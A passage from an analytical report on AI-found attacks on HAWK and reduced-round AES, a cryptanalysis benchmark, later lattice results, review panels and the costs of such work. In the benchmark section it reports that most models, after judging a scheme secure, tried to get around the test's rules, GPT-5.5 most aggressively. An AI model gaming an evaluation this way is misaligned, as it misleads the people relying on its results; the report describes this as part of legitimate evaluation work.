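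According to the abstract, solving problems in at most 3m/8 + 1 dimensions is enough to find the key. Straznickas and Weis give n/2 + 1 for Anthropic's attack. The Bordeaux result has the smaller fraction but is not the stronger one, because m and n are different numbers.

HAWK's number system contains a number that first gives 1 when raised to the power m, and mathematicians call m the conductor. The n in Anthropic's paper is the degree, the number of ordinary fractions needed to write one number in the system. For HAWK, m is twice n, so HAWK-512 has a degree of 512 and a conductor of 1,024. The Bordeaux bound is therefore 3n/4 + 1 in Anthropic's notation. Ducas's earlier result also appears as m/2 + 1 in one paper and n + 1 in the other, which are equal only if m is 2n.

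The table puts the results on one scale. The last column applies the Core-SVP rule to one problem at the size needed for HAWK-512.

| Attack | Formula | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 | Cost of one problem, HAWK-512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducas's 2023 algorithm used directly | n + 1 | 257 | 513 | 1,025 | 2^150 |
| Old attack, as the designers estimated it | none | 211 | 452 | 940 | 2^132 |
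| Bordeaux, 30 July | 3n/4 + 1 | 193 | 385 | 769 | 2^112 |
| Anthropic, 28 July | n/2 + 1 | 129 | 257 | 513 | 2^75 |

Ducas's algorithm was no threat to HAWK when used directly, because it needed more dimensions than the old attack. The Bordeaux result removes about a quarter of those dimensions, and Anthropic's removes about half. For HAWK-512, solving one problem of Anthropic's size takes about 2^37 times less work than solving one of the Bordeaux size.

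The Bordeaux paper is stronger in another respect, because its first result applies to every lattice problem of HAWK's general type over the same number system. Anthropic's proof depends on the particular lattice HAWK uses. The broader result could matter to someone designing a successor to HAWK.

Luo's attack does not belong in the table because it has no published figure. The June attack does not belong there either, because it was not designed to work by searching a lattice with fewer dimensions.

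### The same property of AES, a day later

*The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* reached the archive on 29 July 2026, one day after Anthropic's announcement. Zhenzhen Bao, Jian Guo, Eik List and Haoyang Wang, who work in Beijing, Singapore and Shanghai, study the step in which AES replaces a byte with its reciprocal. They formalise a relation between four bytes that holds across this step even when the cipher adds unknown key bytes before and after it.

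They then use the relation to improve the 2013 attack by Derbez, Fouque and Jean. The relation makes it more efficient to compare the attacker's data with the stored table, and they report saving time and memory in both building the table and the search. The abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the saving is larger or smaller than Anthropic's factor of 200 to 800.

The abstract does not mention AI, Anthropic or the Möbius Bridge, Claude's method for avoiding one of the guesses in the 2013 attack. But the two ideas are clearly related, because both rely on the reciprocal being a Möbius transformation and both save work when the attacker looks for a match. Claude's agent had tried tracking the cross-ratio itself through several rounds, but found that it did not last long enough.

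Bao and colleagues also use the relation in new tests that distinguish three rounds of AES from random data with fewer messages, and in a similar test for four rounds that combines an algebraic property with a structural one. They state that none of this threatens the full cipher.

Four people at several institutions could hardly have produced all this overnight, so they had almost certainly done most of the work before Anthropic's announcement. The announcement may well have affected when they posted it, since researchers who learn that someone else has published a similar result have good reason to release their own draft at once. It may also have affected the timing in Bordeaux, where Mureau and Pellet-Mary added a technical overview to their paper four days after posting it. The cluster of dates at the end of July makes the coincidence look more striking than it was, because it's likely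 that these groups were working on the same problems over the same few months and that the announcement led them to release their results in the same week.

### How ripe were HAWK and AES?

HAWK was ripe for new attacks. Besides the attacks above, Ling had two other papers bearing on it. One, presented at Eurocrypt 2026, halves the dimension of a related problem about quaternions. In a forum message of 30 July, which Saarinen reproduced in his talk, Ling wrote that this potentially reduces HAWK key recovery to a problem in n dimensions. That problem concerns lattices with more algebraic structure, so its dimension is not directly comparable with those in the table. The other paper, by Markus Kirschmer, Ling and Ali Sadreddin, applies work on lattice isomorphism to HAWK and another scheme, DEFI. Ling mentioned in a forum thread that they had submitted it to the CRYPTO conference on 13 February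 (Pucci and Ling 2026, *Revised Digital Signature Scheme*).

*Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026), posted on 21 June, refuted the designers' claim that HAWK had certain extra security properties without modification. These properties are meant to hold even if a dishonest user registers a specially made public key, and HAWK's official code hardly checks such keys. The result does not help anyone recover an honest user's private key.

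In its May report, quoted by Straznickas and Weis, NIST wrote that earlier techniques for this kind of lattice problem "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system. Within three months, two groups had adapted such techniques to attack HAWK. Van Gent and Pulles had already shown how one more known symmetry would affect the scheme. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green thought HAWK was especially suitable for AI because the attack extends well-known tools and doesn't require fundamentally new mathematics.

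It is harder to call AES ripe for a new attack, because specialists had kept working on seven rounds. *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026), a conference talk given in late August, lists attacks from 2021 and 2022 that each take about 2^110 to 2^111 units of time. Those are slower than the 2013 attack, though the 2021 one needs far less memory. Nobody had found the new shortcut in 13 years, and then two groups published closely related ones within two days of each other.

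The idea may have been within reach for a long time but missed because specialists were working on something else. Bao and colleagues write that most recent progress on AES had come from studying its overall structure. They were surprised that nobody had examined whether the reciprocal's well-known properties were useful for attacks of this kind. Claude's agent had noticed a similar gap in its predecessors' notes.

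By August, the new attacks had not yet entered the standard comparisons. The talk by Sun and colleagues still ranks the 2013 attack among the best for seven rounds and omits both July results, although List helped write one of them. The omission probably reflects when they prepared their tables more than any judgement on the new work.

### How much depended on Mythos Preview?

HAWK would probably have been seriously weakened even without Mythos Preview. The weaker form of Anthropic's attack, which uses only complex conjugation, searches a lattice with 3n/2 dimensions, the same number as the Bordeaux lattice. Straznickas and Weis's estimate for this form works out to about 325 dimensions for HAWK-512. By the Core-SVP rule, that would reduce the work needed to solve one problem from 2^132 to about 2^95.

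If the Bordeaux lattice behaves similarly, that paper alone would have removed more than a quarter of HAWK-512's bits of security. Restoring them would have required moving to HAWK-1024, the same change that made the scheme uncompetitive after Anthropic's attack.

Mythos Preview still made the break much larger. Nobody else is known to have reached n/2 + 1, not even the Bordeaux mathematicians, who had helped create the techniques that others were using. Their approach and the weaker form of Anthropic's attack both stop at about 3n/4 + 1. Going further required the second symmetry, which Mythos Preview contributed.

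For AES, the model may have found the shortcut only a little earlier than it would otherwise have been found. Anthropic's agents found theirs in April or later, and it is unclear when the other group found its own. Without a figure for the other group's gain, it is also unclear how much of Anthropic's speed-up would be missing from the literature without the model's work.

Ling drew a stronger conclusion in the message of 30 July, calling the HAWK attack a historic moment in which AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis and saying that the Ling group had been "outpaced by AI in both cases". That description fits the first case, the race to reduce HAWK's dimension, reasonably well. It fits the second, the error in the June paper, less well, because Saarinen, a human expert, chose the target and directed the models in small steps. He worked faster with AI than he would have alone, but he was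 still leading the work. He used models other than Mythos Preview.

Later events also suggest that one company's model is unlikely to remain the only way to find such weaknesses. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, from the security newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that their researchers, working separately, had found other weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models. Both companies are withholding their methods, which gives users time to prepare, but less time if other groups can find the same flaws.

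### Who should get the credit?

Green raised this question in his post and left it open. Anthropic has clear priority for the n/2 + 1 result. It published the HAWK paper by Straznickas and Weis on its own site on 28 July, and HAWK's designers can confirm that they saw the attack in June. The order of papers in the archive is a poor guide, because Straznickas and Weis did not submit theirs there until 3 August, which gave it a later date and a higher number than the Bordeaux paper. The Bordeaux mathematicians deserve credit for a separate result, which they reached by another route. Their weaker bound is some evidence that they worked independently, since it would have been odd to derive it from Anthropic's paper and then post it as new.

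Anthropic published its AES work a day before the other group, but no public evidence independently shows when either group had its idea. It is fairest to cite both papers for using the reciprocal step and to credit each for its own method of exploiting it.

Anthropic's HAWK paper also omits older work that needs credit. Ling pointed out in the message that the literature already contained other ways to reduce HAWK's dimension. Straznickas and Weis cite none of Ling's papers, even though HAWK's designers had advised on attribution. The omission is understandable, since Ling claimed only a potential consequence for HAWK and the new attack does not appear to use that method, but it gives readers an incomplete picture of who had come close.

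Anthropic's forum post credited Claude with the finding, while the paper has two human authors and describes the AI's part in its acknowledgements. Later writers seem likely to follow the author list. *Beyond LWE*, an October 2026 paper on post-quantum assumptions, credits the result to Straznickas and Weis and does not mention the model in its account of the attack. This is a reasonable citation, because the named authors answer for any mistakes, but it is misleading as history given how much of the work the model did. Stating the model's part in the original paper's abstract would fix most of this, because later writers are more likely to read an abstract than the acknowledgements.

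## The attempts that followed: other ciphers, a benchmark and the November lattice results

After the attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES worked, Anthropic tried Mythos Preview on other algorithms, and in July it briefly reported gains against five of them. Anthropic called these experiments preliminary and said the HAWK and AES attacks were still the strongest it had found.

### LEA, Serpent and three smaller gains

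The clearest of the new successes was against LEA, a block cipher for small, low-power devices that is part of an international standard. Researchers had already published an attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds, but it needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts, far more than anyone could collect. Mythos Preview's attack on the same 13 rounds needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, which is about a billion blocks, or 17 gigabytes.

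The LEA attack runs end to end on a desktop computer, so Anthropic could choose a random key and check whether the program recovered it. The company gave the running time as under an hour in one place and a few hours in another, perhaps because some keys are harder to recover. Anthropic was still working out exactly how many plaintexts the attack needs and how it extends to 14 rounds.

Mythos Preview also found what Anthropic called a practical way to recover the whole key from six rounds of Serpent, a 32-round cipher that came second to Rijndael in the AES contest. Anthropic gave no figures and did not say whether it had run the attack in full.

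| Target | Rounds attacked | Earlier published attack | Mythos Preview's attack | Run end to end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 plaintext pairs, 2^86 work | under 2^30 plaintexts | yes |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | over 2^70 plaintext pairs, 2^90 decryptions | "practical", no figures | not stated |
| Salsa20, Poseidon, SHA-1 | not stated | not stated | less than 10 times better | not stated |

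The last row covers Salsa20, which is a stream cipher, and Poseidon and SHA-1, which are hash functions that condense data of any length into a short value. These gains are the hardest to assess because Anthropic did not say which versions it attacked or how it measured the improvement. For the AES attack, two reasonable ways of counting operations gave speed-ups that differed by a factor of four, so a gain of less than ten times could shrink a lot under a different count.

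Anthropic planned to publish the full LEA results after investigating further and hoped to release details of the others. It also announced an academic workshop, to be held within weeks, on the role of language models in security and cryptography research.

Anthropic reported gains against seven algorithms, including HAWK and AES, but did not list the ones that Mythos Preview had attacked without success. Seven gains would be much more remarkable if the model had attacked eight algorithms than if it had attacked eighty.

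### A benchmark that counts failures

Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 191 tasks in *CryptanalysisBench* and recorded which ones each model solved and which it failed to solve.

The eight authors come from ETH Zurich, Anthropic, the University of Haifa, TU Berlin and Tel Aviv University. They include Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who wrote the AES paper, and Orr Dunkelman and Eyal Ronen, two of the six cryptographers thanked in that paper for comments. Dunkelman and Ronen were not complete outsiders to the AES work, since they were also working with Carlini and Nasr on the benchmark.

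Each task covers one algorithm, and 183 of the 191 come from four NIST competitions. The algorithms fall into six families: block ciphers, hash functions, authenticated encryption (which also detects tampering), digital signatures, public-key encryption, and schemes for agreeing on keys. Nobody planted the weaknesses, whereas many earlier tests used toy ciphers or puzzles with a deliberate flaw.

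Tier 1 has 49 algorithms that researchers already know how to break in practice. Tier 2 has the other 142, and for nearly all of them the team could find no published practical attack. Models try the Tier 2 algorithms at full strength and in easy, medium and hard versions that the team weakened. The benchmark also has a challenge set of seven production ciphers, including seven-round AES. Each is cut down to the largest number of rounds that a known attack covers, and that attack is still too slow to run.

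An agent normally gets the algorithm's source code and two hours. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the requests that the standard definition of an attack allows, such as encrypting a chosen message. The agent submits an attack program, which the scoring software runs against a fresh key. Some attacks only have to tell two cases apart. Guessing would be right half the time, so these attacks must succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials. Each model gets two runs at a task and needs a working attack from only one of them.

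This makes the scores hard to dispute, since no person or model has to judge an argument. It also means an attack gets no credit unless a computer can finish running it.

### What the models broke

The team could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work. It tested Mythos 5, a different model from Mythos Preview, through its Anthropic members. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

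| Tasks | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The Tier 1 scores are high, but the attacks in that tier are public and mostly old, so a model may remember an attack instead of working it out. During one task, Mythos 5 wrote that it knew the scheme had been broken but had to "work from first principles".

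The team included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, partly to test for this, because the paper with an efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. The attack recovers a secret that its owner has used with several different public values, and it gets harder with fewer values. The paper's method works with as few as 11. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 succeeded with 25, using a simpler method of their own, but no model succeeded with 15 or 11. None rediscovered the paper's main idea, even in the versions where that attack would have needed the least computation. This is only one scheme, but the result fits Léo Ducas's view of the HAWK attack, that taking a last step is often easier than finding the right direction.

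In Tier 1, the models usually failed after they had found the weakness. Some chose a harder goal than they needed, such as recovering the whole key when forging one message would have been enough. Others handed the problem to general-purpose software that did not finish in time. No model broke SIKE in two hours, although the attack on it had been public since 2022.

When the team gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it solved 47 of the 49 Tier 1 tasks, up from 42, and broke SIKE after nearly nine hours. It also broke 57 Tier 2 versions that it had failed to break in two hours. In about 49 of those cases, the two-hour run had already found the weakness. Mythos 5 spent most of the extra time finding a faster method, writing the program and waiting for it to finish.

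In the two-hour runs, the five models broke 14 different Tier 2 schemes at full strength, but only two of those attacks exploited a real flaw in the design. Ten exploited bugs in the designers' sample code, which a correct program would not have, and two exploited gaps in the written specification.

One of the two flaws was in SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme. SpoC mishandles empty messages, which lets an attacker recover its full 128-bit key after two requests. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this in separate runs. The other flaw was in KINDI, a scheme for agreeing on keys. Its designers had skipped a standard safeguard because they had a proof that KINDI did not need it. Mythos 5 found an attack that recovers the key, which exposed an error in the proof. As far as the team knows, nobody had reported either flaw before.

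Most of the real cryptanalysis in Tier 2 was against the weakened versions, and some of those successes mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 had helped design many of them and sometimes introduced a flaw by accident, for example by making a hash function ignore part of its input. Each model had eight or nine wins that exploited such flaws.

The models also differed in what they did after concluding that a scheme was secure. Most spent their remaining time looking for a way around the rules of the test, GPT-5.5 most aggressively. Opus 4.8 usually built its own copy of the algorithm, tried a real attack on it and then conceded, which was probably right on most of these tasks.

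### Are HAWK and AES typical?

Schneier (2026) wrote in a blog post, *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, that Anthropic had used the benchmark to test Mythos Preview and found the weaknesses in HAWK and reduced-round AES. If that were so, the two attacks would be the best results from a known list of 191 attempts.

Claude seems to have found the attacks separately from the benchmark. Anthropic describes a separate project for each attack, with its own researcher and harness, and says that it helped build the benchmark so that others could study the same abilities. HAWK does not appear to be one of the tasks, because the benchmark's post-quantum schemes come from NIST's earlier selection. Seven-round AES is in the challenge set, but the scoring software could not have recognised Claude's attack because nobody can run it. The benchmark and the attacks are easy to confuse because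 Anthropic announced them in the same post.

The benchmark would have scored both July results as failures or near-failures. Against the practice size of HAWK, the attack takes more than three and a half hours on 96 processor cores, which is probably longer than the test allows. Against the sizes meant for use, the attack is impossible to run, as is the AES attack.

The July runs also had more time than the benchmark allows, days instead of hours. The HAWK workers began with a long review of published research and built on a 2025 paper about the same scheme, while benchmark agents aren't allowed to look up their target or attacks on it. We therefore can't use the benchmark results to judge how often a project like the HAWK one would succeed. The results are a low estimate of what a model can do with more time and access to published research.

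Even so, these later attempts suggest that HAWK was an unusual success. Five models working on 142 schemes found new design flaws in only two, neither of which NIST had chosen as a standard. HAWK, by contrast, was still a serious candidate that specialists were actively studying. The LEA and Serpent attacks look much more typical. Both are practical, but one cipher had most of its rounds removed and the other nearly half. The models in the benchmark also did most of their real cryptanalysis on weakened ciphers.

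The scores also show that this ability is recent. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the Tier 1 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved nine and Opus 4.6 solved 30. Every model stronger than Sonnet 4.5 also solved those nine. A success rate measured in July 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how a later model would perform, and Anthropic was using a later model by November.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography with results from an internal research version of Claude. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the lattices get larger. An outside panel found that the algorithm does not break the current standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because at their actual sizes it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier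 attacks.

Anthropic relied much more on machine-checked proofs than it had in July. It published Lean proofs of 132 main statements, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). The AES paper's one Lean theorem had not covered its main claim, a count of operations. The November result is a theorem about how the work grows with the size of the lattice, a kind of claim that is easier to state in Lean.

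*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared the statements in Lean with those in the papers. Mathematicians who use Lean had urged caution about AI-written proofs earlier in November. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written before Anthropic's release, explains that Lean code is valuable evidence but that readers should run some tests on it first if an AI wrote it. OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code, and nobody had yet run those tests on the code systematically.

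### The review panel

The panel was the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic showed the work to several of them on 16 November. They had two weeks to review it before the assessment and the papers came out on the same day.

CIRG lists among its members Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped design both standards; Phong Nguyen, whose work with Henry Bambury was used in the HAWK attack; and Matthew Green, who had doubted that the AES speed-up would remain after a full accounting. CIRG did not say which members saw the papers early.

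The panel's most useful contribution was an estimate of how many quantum operations the attack would need against real keys, which the Lean proofs could not provide. Even for the smallest versions of the two standards, and with assumptions that favor the attacker, the number is far above 2^1000. The attack would still be impractical if the exponent were off by a few hundred. The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and make this estimate.

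CIRG also expected others to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would matter for real systems. It called its statement an initial assessment and did not say that its members had checked the proofs line by line. When Martin wrote on 1 December, no independent mathematician had checked them that closely.

The public learned of the panel only a day before the assessment, when Steve Weis, the Anthropic employee who had posted the HAWK attack to pqc-forum, mentioned it on X. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Weis then had to explain that CIRG was independent of Anthropic. At that point the panel had not explained on its website how it chose what to review or how it would publish its findings.

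The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and have reputations to protect, so it's reasonable to take its independence seriously. But its first case came from Anthropic, which also decided when the members would see the work. Published rules about which cases the panel takes and how long it gets would make it easier for the panel to resist a company that wanted a quick and favorable statement.

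Martin reported that rumors had been building for two weeks, including false claims that an AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. CIRG's members had received the papers for private review at about the time the rumors began, so talk about the lattice work may have started them. The rumors may also have come from other, unpublished discoveries that the AI companies had reported to the US government.

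### NIST's short statement

On 1 December, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), an explainer from the security firm Trail of Bits, advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now. Ryan thought NIST was best placed to decide what the results meant for the standards, and that working this out would take weeks or months.

NIST (2026) wrote on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government before publication, so NIST may have had more than three days to assess the work, but neither has said when NIST first saw it.

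Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST's statement named no algorithms, gave no technical details and was not linked from NIST's home page. The complaint is fair, because although NIST reached the same conclusion as the panel, it didn't publish a cost estimate, as the panel did, or anything else that other cryptographers could check.

### How the checking changed between July and November

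| | HAWK, July | AES, July | Lattice papers, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers before publication | HAWK's designers | six cryptographers who commented on a draft | several CIRG members, other cryptologists, the US government |
| Time they had | four to eight weeks | not stated | two weeks for the CIRG members |
| Their public verdict | withdrew HAWK the next day | none | assessment on the same day |
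| Main evidence published | paper and a program that recovers HAWK-256 keys | paper, tests of parts of the attack, one Lean theorem | four papers and Lean proofs of 132 statements |

In November Anthropic could also point to a public statement from a named group as evidence that experts had looked at the work. In July it had consulted academics without naming them, so readers had to take the company's word for it.

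The panel had only two weeks to review four papers, while HAWK's designers had at least twice as long to review one. The Lean proofs partly made up for this, because the panel could spend its time on what the results meant instead of looking for errors. The HAWK review was probably still more thorough, since the designers wanted to defend their scheme. The AES attack had the weakest outside check.

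CIRG asked AI companies to report not only their successes but also what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort had gone into each. Anthropic did some of this in November, when it reported that its search had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and that it had tried and failed to turn the quantum algorithm into a practical attack on schemes in use. The July post names five other algorithms that were weakened slightly, but doesn't list the ones Anthropic tried and failed to weaken.

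Publication has since become harder, because the weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December affect cryptography that already protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outside cryptographers can't test the claims by running a program or reading a proof, and they can't yet tell how much of the work the models did.

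## Human labour, computing cost and elapsed time

Anthropic reported about $100,000 in model use and a week or less of searching for the two July attacks, but these figures cover only part of each project. The table combines Anthropic's announcement with the two papers' accounts of who did the work.

| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the target | not disclosed | Anthropic researchers |
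| Built the harness | not disclosed | one researcher; the model later rewrote it |
| Supplied the central idea | two agents | one agent, using earlier agents' notes |
| Steered the search | one operator | one researcher, in five published messages |
| Checked the result | the model's test program, the authors, HAWK's designers | two researchers, who had a model run their tests |
| Wrote the paper | two authors, partly with AI | two authors; AI's share not disclosed |
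| Time to find the attack | about 60 hours, including checks | about a week |
| Further checking | not disclosed | nearly a month |
| Model cost | about $100,000 | about $100,000 |
| Output tokens | not disclosed | about 1 billion |
| Number of agents | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Failed runs | not disclosed | some; number and cost not disclosed |
| Staff hours | not disclosed | several hundred for checking and writing; the rest not disclosed |

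The 60 hours for HAWK are ambiguous. Anthropic also says that a researcher worked with the model on this attack over a week, so the 60 hours could be either the agents' running time or the researcher's working hours that week. If they are running time, the HAWK agents cost about $1,700 an hour and the AES agents about $600, probably because more HAWK agents ran at once or each had more to read.

In both projects, the search took a small share of the elapsed time. The AES idea came on or after 9 April, and Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, up to 110 days later. HAWK's designers had the attack for at least four weeks before publication, more than ten times as long as the 60-hour search. Anthropic wrote that its researchers had spent the vast majority of their time over the previous few months verifying Claude's results.

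### What "mostly autonomously" covers

Anthropic's summary says that Mythos Preview achieved both results "mostly autonomously and mostly without human intervention". It later says the model worked on HAWK "semi-autonomously", with occasional guidance. Straznickas and Weis write in the HAWK paper that the human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the AI's work.

These statements can all be true, because directing a project might take five messages or several hundred. Anthropic published the messages for AES, so readers can judge how much direction it gave, but it published none for HAWK. The paper's wording also allows that people did some of the mathematics. It calls "the majority" of the discoveries AI-assisted, without saying which ones were not, and "mainly" allows for other contributions by the authors.

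It helps to ask what the model was independent at. In both projects it found the central idea largely without help.

There is no evidence that the model could have chosen the problems. People picked AES and kept the model on it. Anthropic doesn't say who picked HAWK, though it was almost certainly someone on the staff. The choice mattered a great deal, since the same $100,000 spent on a scheme with no weakness the model could find would have produced no attack. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* notes that Nasr and Carlini have long records in security research, which would have helped them judge what was worth publishing.

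The researcher also had to keep the model from giving up on AES, while Anthropic reports no such push for HAWK.

The two runs differed most in whether the model could check that its attack was right. On HAWK, it could recover a key and test it with the designers' own code, so it needed much less human judgement. The AES attack had no such test, so people had to judge whether it was correct. The model seems to have been about equally inventive in both cases.

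"Mostly autonomously" is therefore a fair description of the search for ideas. It is wrong for the AES project as a whole if one counts hours of human work, because people spent several hundred hours on the project after the model had finished. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it fits the HAWK project.

### Does $100,000 buy a billion tokens?

If the AES run cost $100,000 and produced a billion output tokens, Anthropic paid at most $100 per million output tokens. The actual rate must have been lower, because the $100,000 also covered input tokens, the tokens the model reads.

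Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the page for the programme that gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, lists a higher price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, a billion output tokens cost $125,000, excluding input. Agents usually use many more input tokens than output tokens, since each step starts from the record of the steps before it. If the AES agents used ten input tokens for every output token, which is only a guess, the input at full price would have added $250,000.

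The two figures are of the same order of magnitude but do not agree. Rounding could explain part of the gap. If the true count was 800 million tokens, the output alone would have cost exactly $100,000, leaving nothing for input.

Discounts could explain more. Anthropic's rate card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, halves every price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. It also lists a charge of 2.5 per cent of the normal input price for text that the system has recently stored. If Mythos Preview had similar terms, the discount on stored text would have made the agents' repeated reading cheap, but it would not have reduced the $125,000 for output. Batch processing would have reduced that charge, but it suits agents badly because an agent needs each answer before it can take the next step.

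The simplest explanation is that Anthropic used a later price. The rate card lists Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, the headline price for this tier of models did not change between June and November. If Anthropic used those rates for the July figure, a billion output tokens would cost $50,000. The other $50,000 would pay for five billion input tokens at full price, or far more if most of them were cached. Anthropic has not said how it calculated the figure.

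### Adding the researchers' time

Two people working 40-hour weeks for four weeks would put in 320 hours, which fits the "hundreds of hours" that Nasr and Carlini report for checking the AES result. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives an hourly cost, so the table uses three assumed rates, including overheads, and adds the labour cost to the $100,000 for the model.

| Staff time on AES | At $100 an hour | At $200 an hour | At $400 an hour |
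|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | $130,000 | $160,000 | $220,000 |
| 600 hours | $160,000 | $220,000 | $340,000 |

If labour is valued at $200 an hour, the total cost is 1.6 to 2.2 times the advertised figure. The Hacker News said the human cost of the AES result was higher than the computing cost. In money, that is true only if labour cost more than about $330 an hour for 300 hours of work, or more than about $170 an hour for 600. A leading AI company could easily pay senior researchers that much, so the claim is plausible but not certain.

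The hours include time the researchers spent learning cryptography, which a specialist would not have needed, so a second project on a similar cipher should take the same people less time. But the hours exclude the time spent building the harness and the time six cryptographers spent commenting on a draft.

The same sum can't be calculated for HAWK without knowing the staff hours. If the operator sat with the agents for all 60 hours, their time would add $12,000 at $200 an hour. Writing the paper, preparing the code for release and corresponding with HAWK's designers would add more. The total was probably still lower than for AES, because the HAWK attack was much easier to check.

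### What a price per discovery leaves out

Unsuccessful searches are probably the largest omission. Anthropic describes the HAWK figure as the cost of the full discovery process. It doesn't say whether the AES figure includes the early runs in which the model gave up, the search for attacks on six rounds, or the tokens the model used later to run the researchers' tests. It also doesn't give the cost of projects that found nothing. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic had spent $100,000 on each of ten targets and succeeded on two, each success would have cost $500,000. The real number of targets is not given, but $100,000 is the cost of a successful search, and someone starting a new one should expect to pay more than that per discovery.

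The cost of training Mythos Preview is harder to account for. Anthropic trained the model for many purposes, so adding the full training cost to two attacks would assign them far too much. It would also count some of that cost twice, because the price Anthropic charges customers presumably helps to pay for training. That price may also be too low to cover all of Anthropic's costs. Ordinary computing costs little by comparison. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, recovering one HAWK-256 key costs less than $20.

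At $200 an hour, Anthropic's figure of $100,000 would pay for 500 hours, or about three months of one researcher's time. It would be remarkable if a specialist could reliably find an attack like the one on HAWK in that time, but nobody has measured this. The mathematicians in Bordeaux and the separate four-person AES team reached related results at almost the same time, but neither group's abstract gives the time spent. Even if they published their hours, the comparison would count only projects that succeeded, as Anthropic's figure does.

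A fair comparison of human teams and models would fix a list of targets in advance and give both the same budget for each target, including time to check the results. The same referees would judge all the results, and the count would include targets where nobody found anything. The comparison would also account for what each side knew at the start. The HAWK agents had van Gent and Pulles's 2025 paper to build on, and nobody's accounting includes the hours people spent on that paper.

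### How quickly the figure dates

Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they report that this cost fell about 13-fold a year, or 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, a search that cost $100,000 in July 2026 would cost about $53,000 in October 2026 and about $7,700 in July 2027.

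The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the rate slows to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Finding attacks like these was a new ability in 2026, so the faster rate may apply. At that rate, the cost would fall to $34,000 in three months.

Other estimates are lower or vary widely. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the cost falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, which would make the same search cost $10,000 to $20,000 in July 2027. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. The rate for cryptanalysis might lie outside that range. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented under their article that prices may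 be falling partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the model released in November. At that rate, a billion output tokens cost $40,000, less than a third of the Mythos Preview price in April.

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee a cheaper search, because a newer model may use more of them. CloudZero reports that Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, costs 20 per cent less per token than Fable 5.1, but independent testing put its cost per task at maximum effort at roughly twice that of Fable 5.1. Newer models can also use fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's example, one OpenAI model needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and another needed about 5 million that December.

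None of these estimates includes human checking. Suppose the model's share of the AES cost falls 13-fold in a year, but checking still takes 300 hours at $200 an hour. The total would then fall from $160,000 to about $68,000, of which $60,000 would be for staff time. If checking also became ten times faster, which Nasr and Carlini think is possible with software that can verify such attacks, the total would be about $14,000.
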